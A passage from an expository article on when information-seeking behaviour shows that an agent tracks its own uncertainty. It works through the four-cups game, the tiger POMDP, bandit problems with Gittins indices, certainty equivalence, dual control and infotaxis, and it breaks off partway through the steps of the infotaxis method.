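# Information-seeking as evidence that an agent tracks its own uncertainty

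## What it means for an agent to track its own uncertainty

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a rat in a maze, a person at a slot machine, a robot, or a language model with a search tool. An agent tracks its own uncertainty if it has both a view of how things probably are and an internal state that reflects how wrong that view might be. Researchers often look for such tracking in behaviour that gathers information, such as an ape peering into a tube before reaching or a program running one more search before answering. This behaviour suggests that the agent knows it lacks information, but does not prove it, because quite simple rules can produce the same behaviour.

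### Four cups

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, trained and tested vision-language models (language models that also take in images) on a game in which one of four cups hides a red cylinder. On each turn the agent either lifts a cup or names a cup as its answer, which ends the game. A right answer earns a reward that shrinks a little with every turn. Suppose the agent lifts cup 1 and finds a green cylinder, then lifts cup 3 and finds nothing. The red cylinder is now under cup 2 or cup 4, with probability one half each.

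The cylinder's position is the hidden state, and what the agent sees under a lifted cup is an observation. The standard model of such situations is the partially observable Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three functions. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, the reward function gives the expected payoff, and the observation function $O$ gives the probability of each observation. With the cups, $T$ and $O$ are trivial because lifting a cup does not move the cylinder and shows exactly what is under the cup.

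The agent can boil its experience down to a best guess, the single state that it takes to be most likely ("cup 2"). Or it can keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state given everything observed so far. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, probability theory dictates how the old belief state $b$ turns into the new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

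The sum accounts for how the world may have changed, the factor $O$ gives more weight to states that predict what the agent saw, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. In the cups example, the update eliminates the cups that the evidence rules out. Each cup starts with a probability of 1/4, which rises to 1/3 for the three remaining cups after the first lift and to 1/2 for the last two after the second.

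The arithmetic is less obvious when actions are unreliable. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent is in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. When the agent tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes west. It starts with a probability of 1/3 on each ordinary square. If it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities from west to east become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another such move, they become 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent has learned from not seeing the goal that it is probably in the fourth square, but it still cannot rule out the other two ordinary squares.

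A correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the past that keeps everything needed to predict or act well. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives the condition as $P(s_t \mid I_t) = P(s_t \mid I_t^C)$, where $I_t$ is the summary and $I_t^C$ is the complete record of what the agent did and saw. In the cups task, the reward also depends on time, so an ideal agent needs only the belief state and the turn number.

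Storing only a best guess does not meet this condition. Suppose an agent that breaks ties in favour of the lower number lifts cups 1 and 3 and then cup 3 again in one history, and cups 1, 3 and 4 in another. Both histories contain three lifts and no red cylinder, and both leave cup 2 as the best guess. After the first, that guess is right half the time, so the agent should lift another cup, whereas after the second it is certain to be right, so the agent should answer. An agent that remembers only "cup 2" has to do the same thing in both cases. A matched-history comparison is a test that uses such a pair of histories, with the same best guess but different uncertainty.

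### What looking can and cannot remove

Lifting cups helps because the cylinder is already somewhere, and looking can reveal where. Now suppose the host tosses a coin after the agent has answered and pays only on heads. The agent is uncertain about the coin too, but lifting cups can't reveal how it will land. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that information can remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is the part due to chance. An agent that seeks information well has to distinguish the two, or it would keep investigating chance events like coin tosses without getting better at predicting them.

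Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a simple example to show that this definition is incomplete. A fair coin fixes a hidden bit. Observations at one location are fresh coin flips unrelated to the bit, and an observation at another location reveals the bit. A learner confined to the first location learns nothing about the bit however many observations it makes, but one observation at the second location would remove its uncertainty. Similarly, if cups 2 and 4 were glued to the table, the agent could lift cups 1 and 3 repeatedly and its probabilities would stay at one half each. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which observations the agent can get, so Young treats reducibility as a property of the uncertainty and the available observations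 together. If the useful observation misleads with probability $\varepsilon$, Young's bound on the reducible uncertainty left after $k$ observations is $(2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)})^k$. For an observation that misleads one time in ten, the bound is $0.6^k$, or about 0.006 after ten observations.

Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on whether the agent may ask questions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position* that a chatbot given an ambiguous request faces irreducible uncertainty if it has to answer at once, but reducible uncertainty if it may ask what the user meant. They also show that researchers disagree about how to measure reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty. If a learner has narrowed an unknown probability down to two candidates, 0 and 1, its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when measured by how much the remaining candidates disagree,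 but almost gone when measured by how many remain. The same dispute would arise in a game with a hundred cups once only two remained.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes deriving the measure of uncertainty from a decision and its associated loss, which suits the study of agents rather well. When two cups are left, the one-half chance of a wrong answer is relevant to the agent's choice, whether that uncertainty is called aleatoric or epistemic.

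Uncertainty belongs to an observer, so the host who hid the cylinder has none about where it is. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, add that uncertainty also depends on what the observer assumes about how its observations were produced. An agent convinced that the host never uses cup 4 is certain of the cylinder's location after lifting cups 1 and 3. It is wrong to be certain, but it may still be tracking its own uncertainty accurately. This matters for every experiment on the subject, because when an experimenter computes a probability of one half, that is the uncertainty of an ideal observer with the true model of the task, which the animal or network being tested may not share.

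### Forms of information-seeking

An action is information-seeking if its value comes at least partly from what it reveals. The definition rests on value rather than type of action because nearly every action both reveals something and changes something. In examples from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later, and a robot that drives on may crash and learn that it was in a dead end. How much an observation is worth depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after the observation instead of before it, minus whatever is lost by making the observation.

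An agent that lifts another cup before naming one is checking before it commits. It has a single decision to make, which it cannot take back, and it delays that decision to learn more.

Directed exploration requires a different game, in which every cup pays out some coins each time the agent lifts it, at an average rate the agent has to learn. Suppose the agent has lifted cup 1 fifty times and cup 2 twice, and both have paid three coins on average. If it now leans towards cup 2, it is exploring in a directed way, because it prefers the option it knows less about, beyond what the expected reward justifies. In random exploration, the agent's choices become more variable without favoring any particular cup. These choices still produce information, which is one reason why a record of what an agent learned is weak evidence of what it was seeking.

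Bayes-adaptive behaviour maximises expected reward while taking into account how each action will change the agent's later beliefs. If cup 2 has paid slightly less than cup 1 so far, trying it again can still make sense with fifty rounds left, because the agent can keep choosing cup 2 if it turns out to be better. Trying it on the last round makes no sense, because the agent can't use what it learns. A fixed bonus for unfamiliar cups would produce directed exploration even on the last round, so varying the number of rounds remaining can help an experimenter distinguish such a bonus from Bayes-adaptive behaviour. The three forms overlap, and an ideal agent in the original cups game has Bayes-adaptive reasons when it checks before committing.

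### Four claims of rising strength

When someone concludes from behaviour like this that an agent tracks its uncertainty, the conclusion can mean any of four things.

1. The agent's behaviour varies with its uncertainty.
2. Its internal state carries the uncertainty.
3. Its choices depend on that internal quantity.
4. It represents its own ignorance as such.

An agent can satisfy the first without the second. Suppose lifted cups stay on their sides and the agent follows one rule: if no red cylinder is in view and a cup is still upright, it lifts that cup; otherwise, it answers. This agent searches longer when more is unresolved and stops when the matter is settled, but it remembers nothing, because the cups' positions show which ones it has already lifted. If each cup were set upright again after the lift, the agent might keep lifting cup 1 forever.

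Whenever an agent acts differently, something inside it must also differ, even if only the image on its camera. So the claim that an internal state carries uncertainty needs more support than a correlation at one moment. Walker and colleagues describe a brain-imaging experiment by Vilares and others in which people judged the centre of a cloud of dots. Activity in early visual cortex rose when the dots were more scattered. Scatter makes the centre harder to judge, but it is also a visible feature of the picture, and visual cortex responds to those. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) lists the further requirements: the response should be sensitive to the quantity in question, specific to it, and unchanged by other features. For the cups, the memory should differ between two matched histories even when the table looks the same at the end of both.

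The usual tool for checking this in an artificial agent is a probe, a separate model trained to read some quantity from the agent's internal activity. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) let a simulated agent wander through a square room, seeing only a small patch at a time, and trained a network to predict what it would see many steps ahead. A probe then estimated the agent's position from the network's memory. Training the probe did not alter the network, so the probe could use only information the network already held. At first, the probe's estimate was spread over many cells. It narrowed to three neighbouring cells when the top wall came into view at step 32, and to one about twenty steps later.

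A probe can mislead, though. Guo and colleagues' probes located objects well in a three-dimensional room where the objects always stood in the same places, but the researchers concluded that the probes had memorised those places. In rooms where the objects were shuffled, the probes found almost nothing about their positions.

A successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information the probe reads. Guo and colleagues' agent had a detailed record of its uncertainty in memory, but it moved at random, so none of its steps depended on that record. Similarly, an agent in the cups game could remember everything it has seen perfectly and still always answer after the second lift, whatever it has seen.

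Sin and colleagues had their models write a line before each action listing the answers they still considered possible. Before training on when to stop, the models answered anyway on 3 to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and the line still listed several answers, depending on the model and the task. After training, the range was 0.1 to 2.2%. The line is text that the model writes, so it may not match the network's internal state. Still, the results show how often a model can state that it is uncertain and stop anyway. Psychologists draw the same distinction between monitoring what one knows and controlling what one does about it.

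A researcher has to change an internal quantity to find out whether an agent's choices depend on it. An intervention does this by directly changing the agent's memory or activations and observing the effect on its behaviour. Suppose the agent has lifted cup 1 once and cup 3 twice, and the researcher replaces its memory with the one it would have had after lifting cups 1, 3 and 4. Nothing on the table has changed, and the best guess is still cup 2. If the agent now answers when it would otherwise have lifted another cup, its choice depends on the part of its memory that differs, which is the uncertainty.

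*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* describes work by Komura and colleagues on monkeys that judged the direction of motion and could opt out of a trial by choosing a safe option. The firing of neurons in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, correlated with how likely a monkey was to opt out. When the experimenters silenced these neurons with a drug, the monkeys opted out more often but judged the motion as well as before, so the drug seems to have reduced their confidence. It could also have made the safe option more attractive, which experiments of this kind need to control for.

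An agent whose choices depend on an internal measure of uncertainty may still not represent itself as uncertain. For example, an agent could store four probabilities, one for each cup that might hide the cylinder, and answer once the largest passes 0.95. Changing the numbers changes when it answers, so the first three claims hold. But the numbers only represent where the cylinder might be, such as under cup 2 or cup 4 at even odds, and not the fact that the agent doesn't know where it is. Metacognition in the strict sense requires the agent to represent its own uncertainty, which the review *Metacognition* describes as a second-order judgement about the certainty of a first-order state.

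A report of confidence does not by itself show that an agent tracks its own uncertainty. One model in that review equates confidence with the strength of the evidence for one option over another, which the four-number agent already has and could print on request. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* similarly notes that the output layer of a neural network commonly yields a certainty score.

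It would be more telling if an agent took its own fallibility into account. For example, after a long distraction it might lift cup 1 again even though its memory lists cup 1 as empty, because it treats that memory as possibly wrong. But an engineer could get the same behaviour by adding "the record is corrupted" to the list of hidden states and applying ordinary belief updating. The boundary between uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about oneself therefore depends partly on what one counts as part of the agent, and a behavioural test alone is unlikely to determine where that boundary lies.

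## When the best action depends on uncertainty

Behaviour can show that an agent tracks its uncertainty only if the best action in the task depends on that uncertainty. If confident and uncertain agents should act the same way, acting well does not show which kind an agent is. We can use decision theory to distinguish the two kinds of task, starting with how much the agent should value an observation.

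### What an observation is worth

Suppose an agent can choose an action $a$ now, or first make an observation with possible results $e$ and choose afterwards. Let $U(a,s)$ be the payoff of action $a$ when the hidden state is $s$, and let $c$ be the cost of observing. The value of information is then

$$\mathrm{VOI} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid e)\,U(a,s)\;-\;\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)\;-\;c$$

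In the first term the agent picks the best action for each result and the formula averages over the results, whereas in the second the agent has to pick one action for all of them. If two cups are left in the cups game and a right answer earns a reward of 1, answering at once is worth 1/2 and answering after another lift is worth 1. So the lift is worth 1/2, minus any reward the agent loses by taking another turn.

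In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page proof that the first term is never smaller than the second, so free information never lowers the expected payoff of an ideal chooser. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof and finds forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s and a paper that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. The proof is short. By Bayes's theorem, $P(e)\,P(s\mid e)$ equals $P(s)\,P(e\mid s)$, so we can write $f(a,e)$ for $\sum_s P(s)\,P(e\mid s)\,U(a,s)$, and the comparison becomes

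$$\sum_e \max_a f(a,e)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_e f(a,e)$$

This holds for any function $f$. An agent that waits for the result before deciding can always ignore it and act as it would have without it, so waiting can't make the agent worse off on average. The two sides are equal when one action is at least as good as every other whatever the result is. In that case the observation is worth nothing to the agent, even if the agent learns a lot from it, because it can't improve the decision.

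This argument depends heavily on the assumption of an "ideal chooser". In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms points out that the observation must not change the world, and recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the best action. An agent that expects to draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence has a reason to avoid it.

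Even these conditions aren't quite enough. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but only if she doesn't know who the villain is, so she is right to refuse a free plot summary. In another of his cases, a reliable predictor has put money in one of two boxes. If she expected the agent to look out of the window before choosing, she put $1 in the black box. Otherwise she put $2 in the white box. The agent thinks either prediction equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, for an average of $1. If it does look, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this and takes the black box, which it valued at only 50 cents on average before looking. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, by Bradley and Steele (2016), shows that the theorem also fails for agents whose probabilities are ranges instead of exact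 numbers, at least under the plausible decision rules for such agents. So an agent that turns down free information may still be well aware of how unsure it is.

Accepting free information is even weaker evidence that an agent tracks its uncertainty. In the ordinary cases that Good had in mind, looking is never worse than not looking, so a machine built to look every time will do as well as an ideal reasoner without tracking its uncertainty. The best action depends on uncertainty only when looking has some downside.

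### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues use a small example that has become standard. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It receives +10 for opening the door with the reward and −100 for opening the tiger's door. The agent can also listen, for which it receives −1. It then hears a growl from the left or the right, which matches the tiger's true side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind either door at random and the game starts again.

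Before any growl, opening either door is worth $(10-100)/2=-45$. After one growl from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is worth $0.85\times 10-0.15\times 100=-6.5$. After two growls from the left, the probability rises to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)$, or about 0.97. Growls from opposite sides cancel exactly, so the probability depends only on the lead, the number of growls from one side minus the number from the other.

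| Lead | Probability that the tiger is on the leading side | Expected payoff of opening the other door | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | listen |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | listen |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 | open |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 | open |

After one growl, a second is worth listening for because the agent may go on listening if the two disagree. Suppose instead that the agent has heard one growl from the left and must open a door straight after the next one. Another growl from the left would make the right-hand door worth +6.7. A growl from the right would bring the odds back to even, and the right-hand door would then be no worse than the left-hand one. Opening the right-hand door is a best choice in both cases, so by Good's condition the second growl is worth nothing, and listening for it would reduce the agent's reward by 1. An agent that can keep listening until one side leads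 by two growls listens about 2.7 times per door on average and earns about +4.0 per door after subtracting 1 for each time it listens. Opening after a single growl gives −7.5.

A lead of three makes the choice safer than a lead of two. It would be the better stopping point if the game ended with the first door and delay carried no penalty beyond the one for listening, with an expected total of about +5.2 against +4.0. But the game continues, so time spent listening postpones the next reward. The effect of this delay depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step it has to wait. A worked solution on R-universe, a site that hosts software packages for the statistical language R, uses a discount factor of 0.75 and finds that the agent should open at a lead of two, with an expected total of 1.93. Waiting for a lead of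 three would give about 0.60. Two is also better than three at a discount factor of 0.95, by about 19.4 to 16.3.

### Listening without wanting to know

The tiger problem is a worse test of information-seeking than it looks, because listening can be the best action even when the information is useless. An agent with one action left can't use anything it hears, yet Kaelbling and colleagues find that it should still listen whenever the probability that the tiger is on the left is between 0.10 and 0.90. In that range, listening has a reward of −1, opening either door has a lower expected reward, and the agent has no other way to avoid opening a door.

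A short-sighted agent could compute the correct probabilities and always take the action with the best immediate expected payoff. At a lead of zero or one it would listen, because listening yields −1 while opening a door yields −45 or −6.5 on average. At a lead of two it would open a door. This is the optimal policy, even though the agent places no value on information. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman describe a similar planning method, which chooses each action as if all uncertainty will vanish one step later. They note that it never acts to gain information and can therefore do badly. On the tiger problem, though, it would act optimally, because it expects the same future after every action and so chooses by immediate payoff.

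Two changes to the task would distinguish the short-sighted agent from one that values what it could learn. The first is to add the option of waiting, with a reward of 0. The short-sighted agent would wait forever, because 0 is better than the −1 for listening, whereas the other agent would still listen. The second is to make the growls less reliable. With growls that are correct 65% of the time, the short-sighted agent opens a door at a lead of four, when its probability reaches 0.92, but the optimal policy that Kaelbling and colleagues computed keeps listening until the lead is five.

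An agent may also want information for its own sake. Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, simulated two foragers that had to work out which of two options was more likely to give a reward, when the answer sometimes changed after a decision. Both updated their probabilities in the same way, but one acted to maximise its reward and the other to reduce its uncertainty as far as possible. They explored and committed in much the same pattern as conditions changed. The first got slightly more reward on average, while the second got rewards more consistently. So it is hard to tell from behaviour why an agent gathers information, but in all of these cases the agent uses its uncertainty to decide what to do.

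### Matched histories

The tiger problem, like the cups, lets us compare two histories that lead to the same best guess. Whether the agent has heard one growl from the left or two, its best guess is that the tiger is on the left, but it should listen again after one growl and open the other door after two. To follow the right policy, the agent must therefore be in a different memory state after each history.

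This pair makes a weak experiment because the agent has listened once in one history and twice in the other, so an agent that always listens twice would treat them differently whatever the growls were. A better experiment would play three growls before the agent may act, either right-left-left or left-left-left. Both sequences end with two growls from the left and make the left the best guess, but the left leads by one growl in the first and by three in the second. An agent that tracks its uncertainty should listen again after the first and open the right-hand door after the second. An agent that opens whenever two growls in a row agree, which is one of several simple rules that imitate the tiger policy, would open both times and lose 6.5 on average after the first sequence.

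An agent that acts the same after both sequences may still have stored the difference and failed to use it.

### How little memory the tiger needs

An agent can solve the tiger problem by storing a probability and updating it with Bayes's theorem after each growl, or by using a finite-state controller, which is a policy with a small fixed set of memory states and rules for moving between them. The controller contains no probabilities. Cassandra and colleagues give the optimal policy in this form, as a graph with five nodes. The agent listens in the central node, where it has heard as many growls from the left as from the right, and in two more nodes, which stand for one extra growl on the left and one extra on the right. In the remaining two nodes it opens a door. The agent only has to remember which node it is in and follow the arrow for whatever it hears next.

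So an agent can check correctly without representing a full probability distribution. The designers used probabilities to find the graph, but evolution or training might find the same graph by trial and error. Either way, an observer who watched the finished agent for a million rounds would see it behave like an ideal reasoner and would have evidence that it has five distinguishable memory states.

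Does an agent that counts growls track its uncertainty? There is a good case for saying that it does. If each growl is correct with probability 0.85, a lead of $n$ growls from the left fixes the probability that the tiger is on the left:

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1+(0.15/0.85)^{n}}$$

The lead is the log odds in different units, since each growl moves the log odds up or down by about 1.73. The foragers of Barendregt and colleagues, which are ideal by construction, keep this kind of running sum and use it as their belief. A counter of net growls is therefore a sufficient statistic for the tiger's position. The agent's choices also depend on the counter, so if someone secretly changed it from one to two, the agent would open a door.

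The case against is that the counter records the lead in growls but not how reliable each growl is. Suppose the growls are now correct only 65% of the time. A lead of two then gives a probability of about 0.78 that the tiger is on the side with more growls, and opening the other door has an expected value of about −15. An agent with the old controller would open it anyway, because nothing in its memory has changed. To act optimally, it would need to wait for a lead of five, which takes eleven memory states instead of five. The best stopping point also depends on the payoffs. Cassandra and colleagues found that as the tiger becomes less dangerous, the best policy first listens only once and then doesn't listen at all. An agent that stored a probability could work out its new stopping point from the new payoffs, whereas the five-node agent would need a new graph.

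Both answers seem right to me as far as they go, and the dispute is mostly about how much the word "track" should promise.

The counter tracks its uncertainty in the sense that its memory carries the uncertainty and guides its actions. It falls short if tracking also requires that the agent could use its uncertainty for a decision it has never faced. An experimenter can test for this stronger ability by changing the reliability of the growls or the size of the penalty, making the change known to the agent, and checking whether the stopping point moves before the agent has had time to learn from new losses.

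An agent may also need much less or much more memory than its belief state would suggest. Cassandra and colleagues describe a grid of sixteen squares that all look alike except for the goal in the bottom right corner. The best policy alternates between moving down and moving right, which takes two memory states, although an ideal observer's probabilities would differ on each visit to the "down" state. Kaelbling and colleagues note that some problems with only two hidden states require an agent to count without limit, so no finite controller is optimal.

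### Two slot machines with the same average

The tiger's position is a fact about the current round. In many problems the agent is unsure about something more lasting, such as how often a slot machine pays. Take two machines, usually called arms, each of which pays one coin or nothing with a fixed chance that the agent doesn't know. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe what the agent believes about such a chance. Beta(1,1) treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, each win adds one to the first number, and each loss adds one to the second. The mean and standard deviation of Beta($\alpha,\beta$) are

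$$\mu=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}}$$

Suppose the agent has seen one win and one loss on the first arm, which gives Beta(2,2), and 19 wins and 19 losses on the second, which gives Beta(20,20). Both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are about 0.22 and 0.08. In a 1921 passage that Torsell quotes, the economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether, when two probabilities are equal, we should prefer to act on the one based on more knowledge. He found the question "highly perplexing".

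With one pull left, the choice of arm doesn't affect the expected payoff, since either arm pays with probability one half. With two pulls left, the agent should start with the first arm, which it knows less about. If that arm wins, its mean rises to 0.6 and the agent pulls it again. If it loses, its mean falls to 0.4 and the agent switches to the second arm, whose mean is still 0.5. The expected total is $0.5+0.5\times 0.6+0.5\times 0.5=1.05$. Starting with the second arm gives only about 1.006, because one win or loss moves its mean by about 0.012 and so hardly helps with the next choice.

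This is a small Bayes-adaptive decision problem. The trick is to treat the unknown chances as hidden states that never change, so that the agent's belief about them becomes part of the situation it plans for. If $B$ is the current belief about both arms, $\mu_i$ the mean for arm $i$, and $B_i^+$ and $B_i^-$ the beliefs after a win and a loss on that arm, the best expected total with $n$ pulls left is

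$$V_n(B)=\max_i\left[\mu_i+\mu_i\,V_{n-1}(B_i^+)+(1-\mu_i)\,V_{n-1}(B_i^-)\right]$$

The first $\mu_i$ is the payout the agent expects now, and the other two terms are the payout it expects later, after learning from the result of this pull. The equation has no separate bonus for curiosity. Some researchers claim that neural networks trained on many such problems approximate its solution.

Working through every possible future quickly becomes impractical as the pulls and arms multiply. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found a way to score each arm separately. The score, now called the Gittins index, is the best ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that the agent can achieve by pulling the arm and stopping whenever it likes:

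$$G=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at pull $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\tau$ is a stopping rule that may depend on the results so far. The index $G$ is the guaranteed payment per pull that makes the agent indifferent between taking the payment permanently and trying the arm first. Pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal if the arms are independent, each arm changes only when the agent pulls it, and the game continues indefinitely with discounting.

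A version with at most two pulls and no discounting shows how uncertainty raises the index. For Beta(2,2), the best plan is to pull once and pull again only after a win. This gives an expected reward of 0.8 over an expected 1.5 pulls, or 0.533 per pull. The same plan gives 0.504 for Beta(20,20). Both arms have a mean of 0.5, so the index exceeds the mean by 0.033 for the less familiar arm and by 0.004 for the familiar one.

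An agent that stores only one index per arm can make the next choice but cannot learn from the result. An arm known to win with probability exactly 0.533 has the same two-pull index as a Beta(2,2) arm, yet a loss should lower the Beta(2,2) arm's index and leave the known arm's index unchanged. To keep choosing well, the agent has to remember more than the index, and a tally of wins and losses for each arm is enough. This tally raises the same question as the count of growls, and the same two answers are available.

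### When uncertainty makes no difference

In other problems an agent can act perfectly on its best guess alone. Imagine a boat that is $x$ metres off course, and a helmsman who can shift it by $u$ metres. The penalty is the square of the remaining error plus the square of the effort, $(x+u)^2+u^2$. If the helmsman's estimate of $x$ has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected penalty is

$$(m+u)^2+\sigma^2+u^2$$

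The best shift is $u=-m/2$, whatever $\sigma$ is. A helmsman who believes that the boat is 4 metres off course should shift it back by 2, whether the standard deviation of the estimate is 1 metre or 10. The greater uncertainty raises the expected penalty from 9 to 108.

The result extends to any number of steps in linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, where the state changes linearly with the action, the penalties are quadratic, and the noise in both the motion and the measurements is Gaussian. The best action is then $u_t=-K_t\hat{x}_t$, where $\hat{x}_t$ is the estimated mean of the state and $K_t$ is the same multiplier that would be best if the agent knew the state exactly. This property, called certainty equivalence, holds over many steps because the agent's actions don't affect how uncertain it will be later. An engineer can calculate the variance of the agent's estimate at every step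 before the system is switched on, and the agent can't reduce that variance by choosing different actions.

A researcher therefore can't tell from good performance in such a task whether the agent tracks its uncertainty. The agent should give a new measurement more weight when its old estimate is poor, so the right weights depend on the variance. But these weights follow a predictable course and normally settle to a constant, so an engineer can build them in and leave the agent to carry only the estimate. If the quality of the measurements varied unpredictably, the right weights would too, and a researcher could look for tracked uncertainty in how the agent revises its estimate, even though its choice of action would still depend only on the mean.

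A robot's sensors make a similar difference in practice. Taylor, Berrueta and Murphey (2021), in *Active Learning in Robotics*, observe that a robot with a camera or radar gets plenty of information without moving, while one that relies on touch has to make contact. An observer can learn much more about what the second robot is unsure of from the way it moves.

### Dual control

In his work on "dual control", from 1960 onwards, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied the case where actions do affect later uncertainty. He pointed out that a controller facing an unknown system must both steer the system and find out how it responds. These aims can conflict, because the action that steers best now may reveal little about the system.

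Suppose that the boat's rudder has an unknown effect $b$, so that the next position is $x+bu$ plus some random noise, and that the only penalty is the square of the position after each step. If the helmsman's estimate of $b$ has mean $\hat{b}$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$, the best action for a single step is

$$u=-\frac{\hat{b}\,x}{\hat{b}^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

When $\hat{b}=1$, the helmsman should correct the whole error if there is no uncertainty, but only half of it if $\sigma_b=1$. Uncertainty now makes the best action more cautious. Over several steps, however, caution slows learning. The precision of the helmsman's knowledge of $b$, which is one divided by its variance, grows at each step by $u^2$ divided by the variance of the noise, so the helmsman learns little about $b$ from a small action and nothing if $u=0$.

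The conflict is sharpest when the helmsman doesn't know which way the rudder works, so that $\hat{b}=0$. A helmsman who follows the formula then does nothing, learns nothing about $b$, and so does nothing at every later step. Suppose the boat is 10 metres off course, with $\sigma_b=1$ and noise of variance 1. If the helmsman does nothing, the expected penalty over two steps is 203. Turning the rudder by 3 units in either direction on the first step raises that step's expected penalty from 101 to 110, but the helmsman learns enough about $b$ to reduce the expected total to about 144.

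That first turn of the rudder is useful evidence that the helmsman tracks his uncertainty about $b$. A controller that acted on its best guess, or one that was merely cautious, would have no reason to make it. A controller with noisy output might make it by accident, so the researcher should check whether the turns become rarer once $b$ is known and whether they disappear on the last step.

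## Simulated agents that search and check without a probability distribution

An agent that follows a fixed rule can look as careful as one that weighs probabilities. Simulations can show how well such rules work, because the programmer knows exactly what the agent stores. If a simulated agent searches and checks well without storing probabilities, an animal or a trained network that does the same may not store any either.

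### Rules that nearly solve the tiger problem

In the tiger problem with growls that are correct 85% of the time, the optimal agent listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. A simpler agent could remember only the last growl and stop listening once it hears the same side twice in a row. If the growls come from the left, the right and the right again, the simpler agent opens the left-hand door, but the optimal agent listens again because the right leads by only one.

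Such disagreements occur in only about 15% of rounds. If the first two growls match, both agents open a door. If the growls alternate at first, the agents still stop together when the first side to growl twice in a row is also the side that growled first, since that side then leads by two. The simpler agent avoids the tiger 95% of the time and earns about +2.3 per door after the penalties for listening, compared with 97% and +4.0 for the optimal agent. Someone who saw only these results could easily conclude that the simpler agent weighs the evidence.

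A cruder agent always listens five times and goes with the majority. It avoids the tiger 97% of the time and earns +2.1 per door. Its behavior shows that it isn't tracking its uncertainty, because it keeps listening even when the first three growls come from the same side and the last two can't change the majority.

When growls are correct only 65% of the time, the best lead at which to stop listening rises from two to five. Opening a door has an expected reward of −4.9 at a lead of three and only +1.5 at a lead of four. An agent that still opens at a lead of two loses about 18 per door, or 3.9 per step, whereas listening forever loses only 1 per step. Waiting for a lead of five reduces the loss to about 0.6 per step.

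An agent that weighs the evidence can make this change without a new rule. A growl that is correct 85% of the time moves the log odds by 1.73, and one that is correct 65% of the time moves them by 0.62. If the agent opens a door once its probability passes 0.95, it stops at the right lead in both games.

A programmer could still imitate this by giving the agent two stored thresholds, one for each game. Mixing loud and faint growls within a round would reveal the imitation. Suppose that loud growls are correct 85% of the time and faint ones 65%, and that the agent has practised only on rounds in which all the growls were equally loud. Opening the right-hand door is worth +6.7 after two loud growls from the left, +0.5 after one loud and one faint, and −15 after two faint, although the count and the best guess are the same in all three cases. An agent that combines evidence can work out the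 mixed case, but an agent that relies on stored thresholds has none for it.

### Infotaxis

Researchers have compared agents that use probabilities with agents that don't most thoroughly on the task of finding the source of a smell. Turbulence breaks a smell into patches, so an agent downwind of the source smells nothing most of the time and occasionally catches a brief whiff. The concentration at any one moment doesn't show which way to go.

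The physicist Massimo Vergassola and colleagues proposed a search method called infotaxis, in which the agent keeps a map of how likely the source is to be in each cell of a grid. Loisy and Eloy (2022), in *Searching for a source without gradients*, trace the idea back to work by Cassandra and colleagues on robot navigation. On each step, the agent does the following:

1. For each neighbouring cell, it lists what it might find there: the source, no odour, one odour particle, two particles, and so on.
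2. It uses the map to calculate how likely each result is, and Bayes's theorem to calculate what the map would look like afterwards.
3. It measures how uncertain each of these future maps is, and averages over the results.
4. It moves to the cell with the lowest average and updates the map with what it actually finds.

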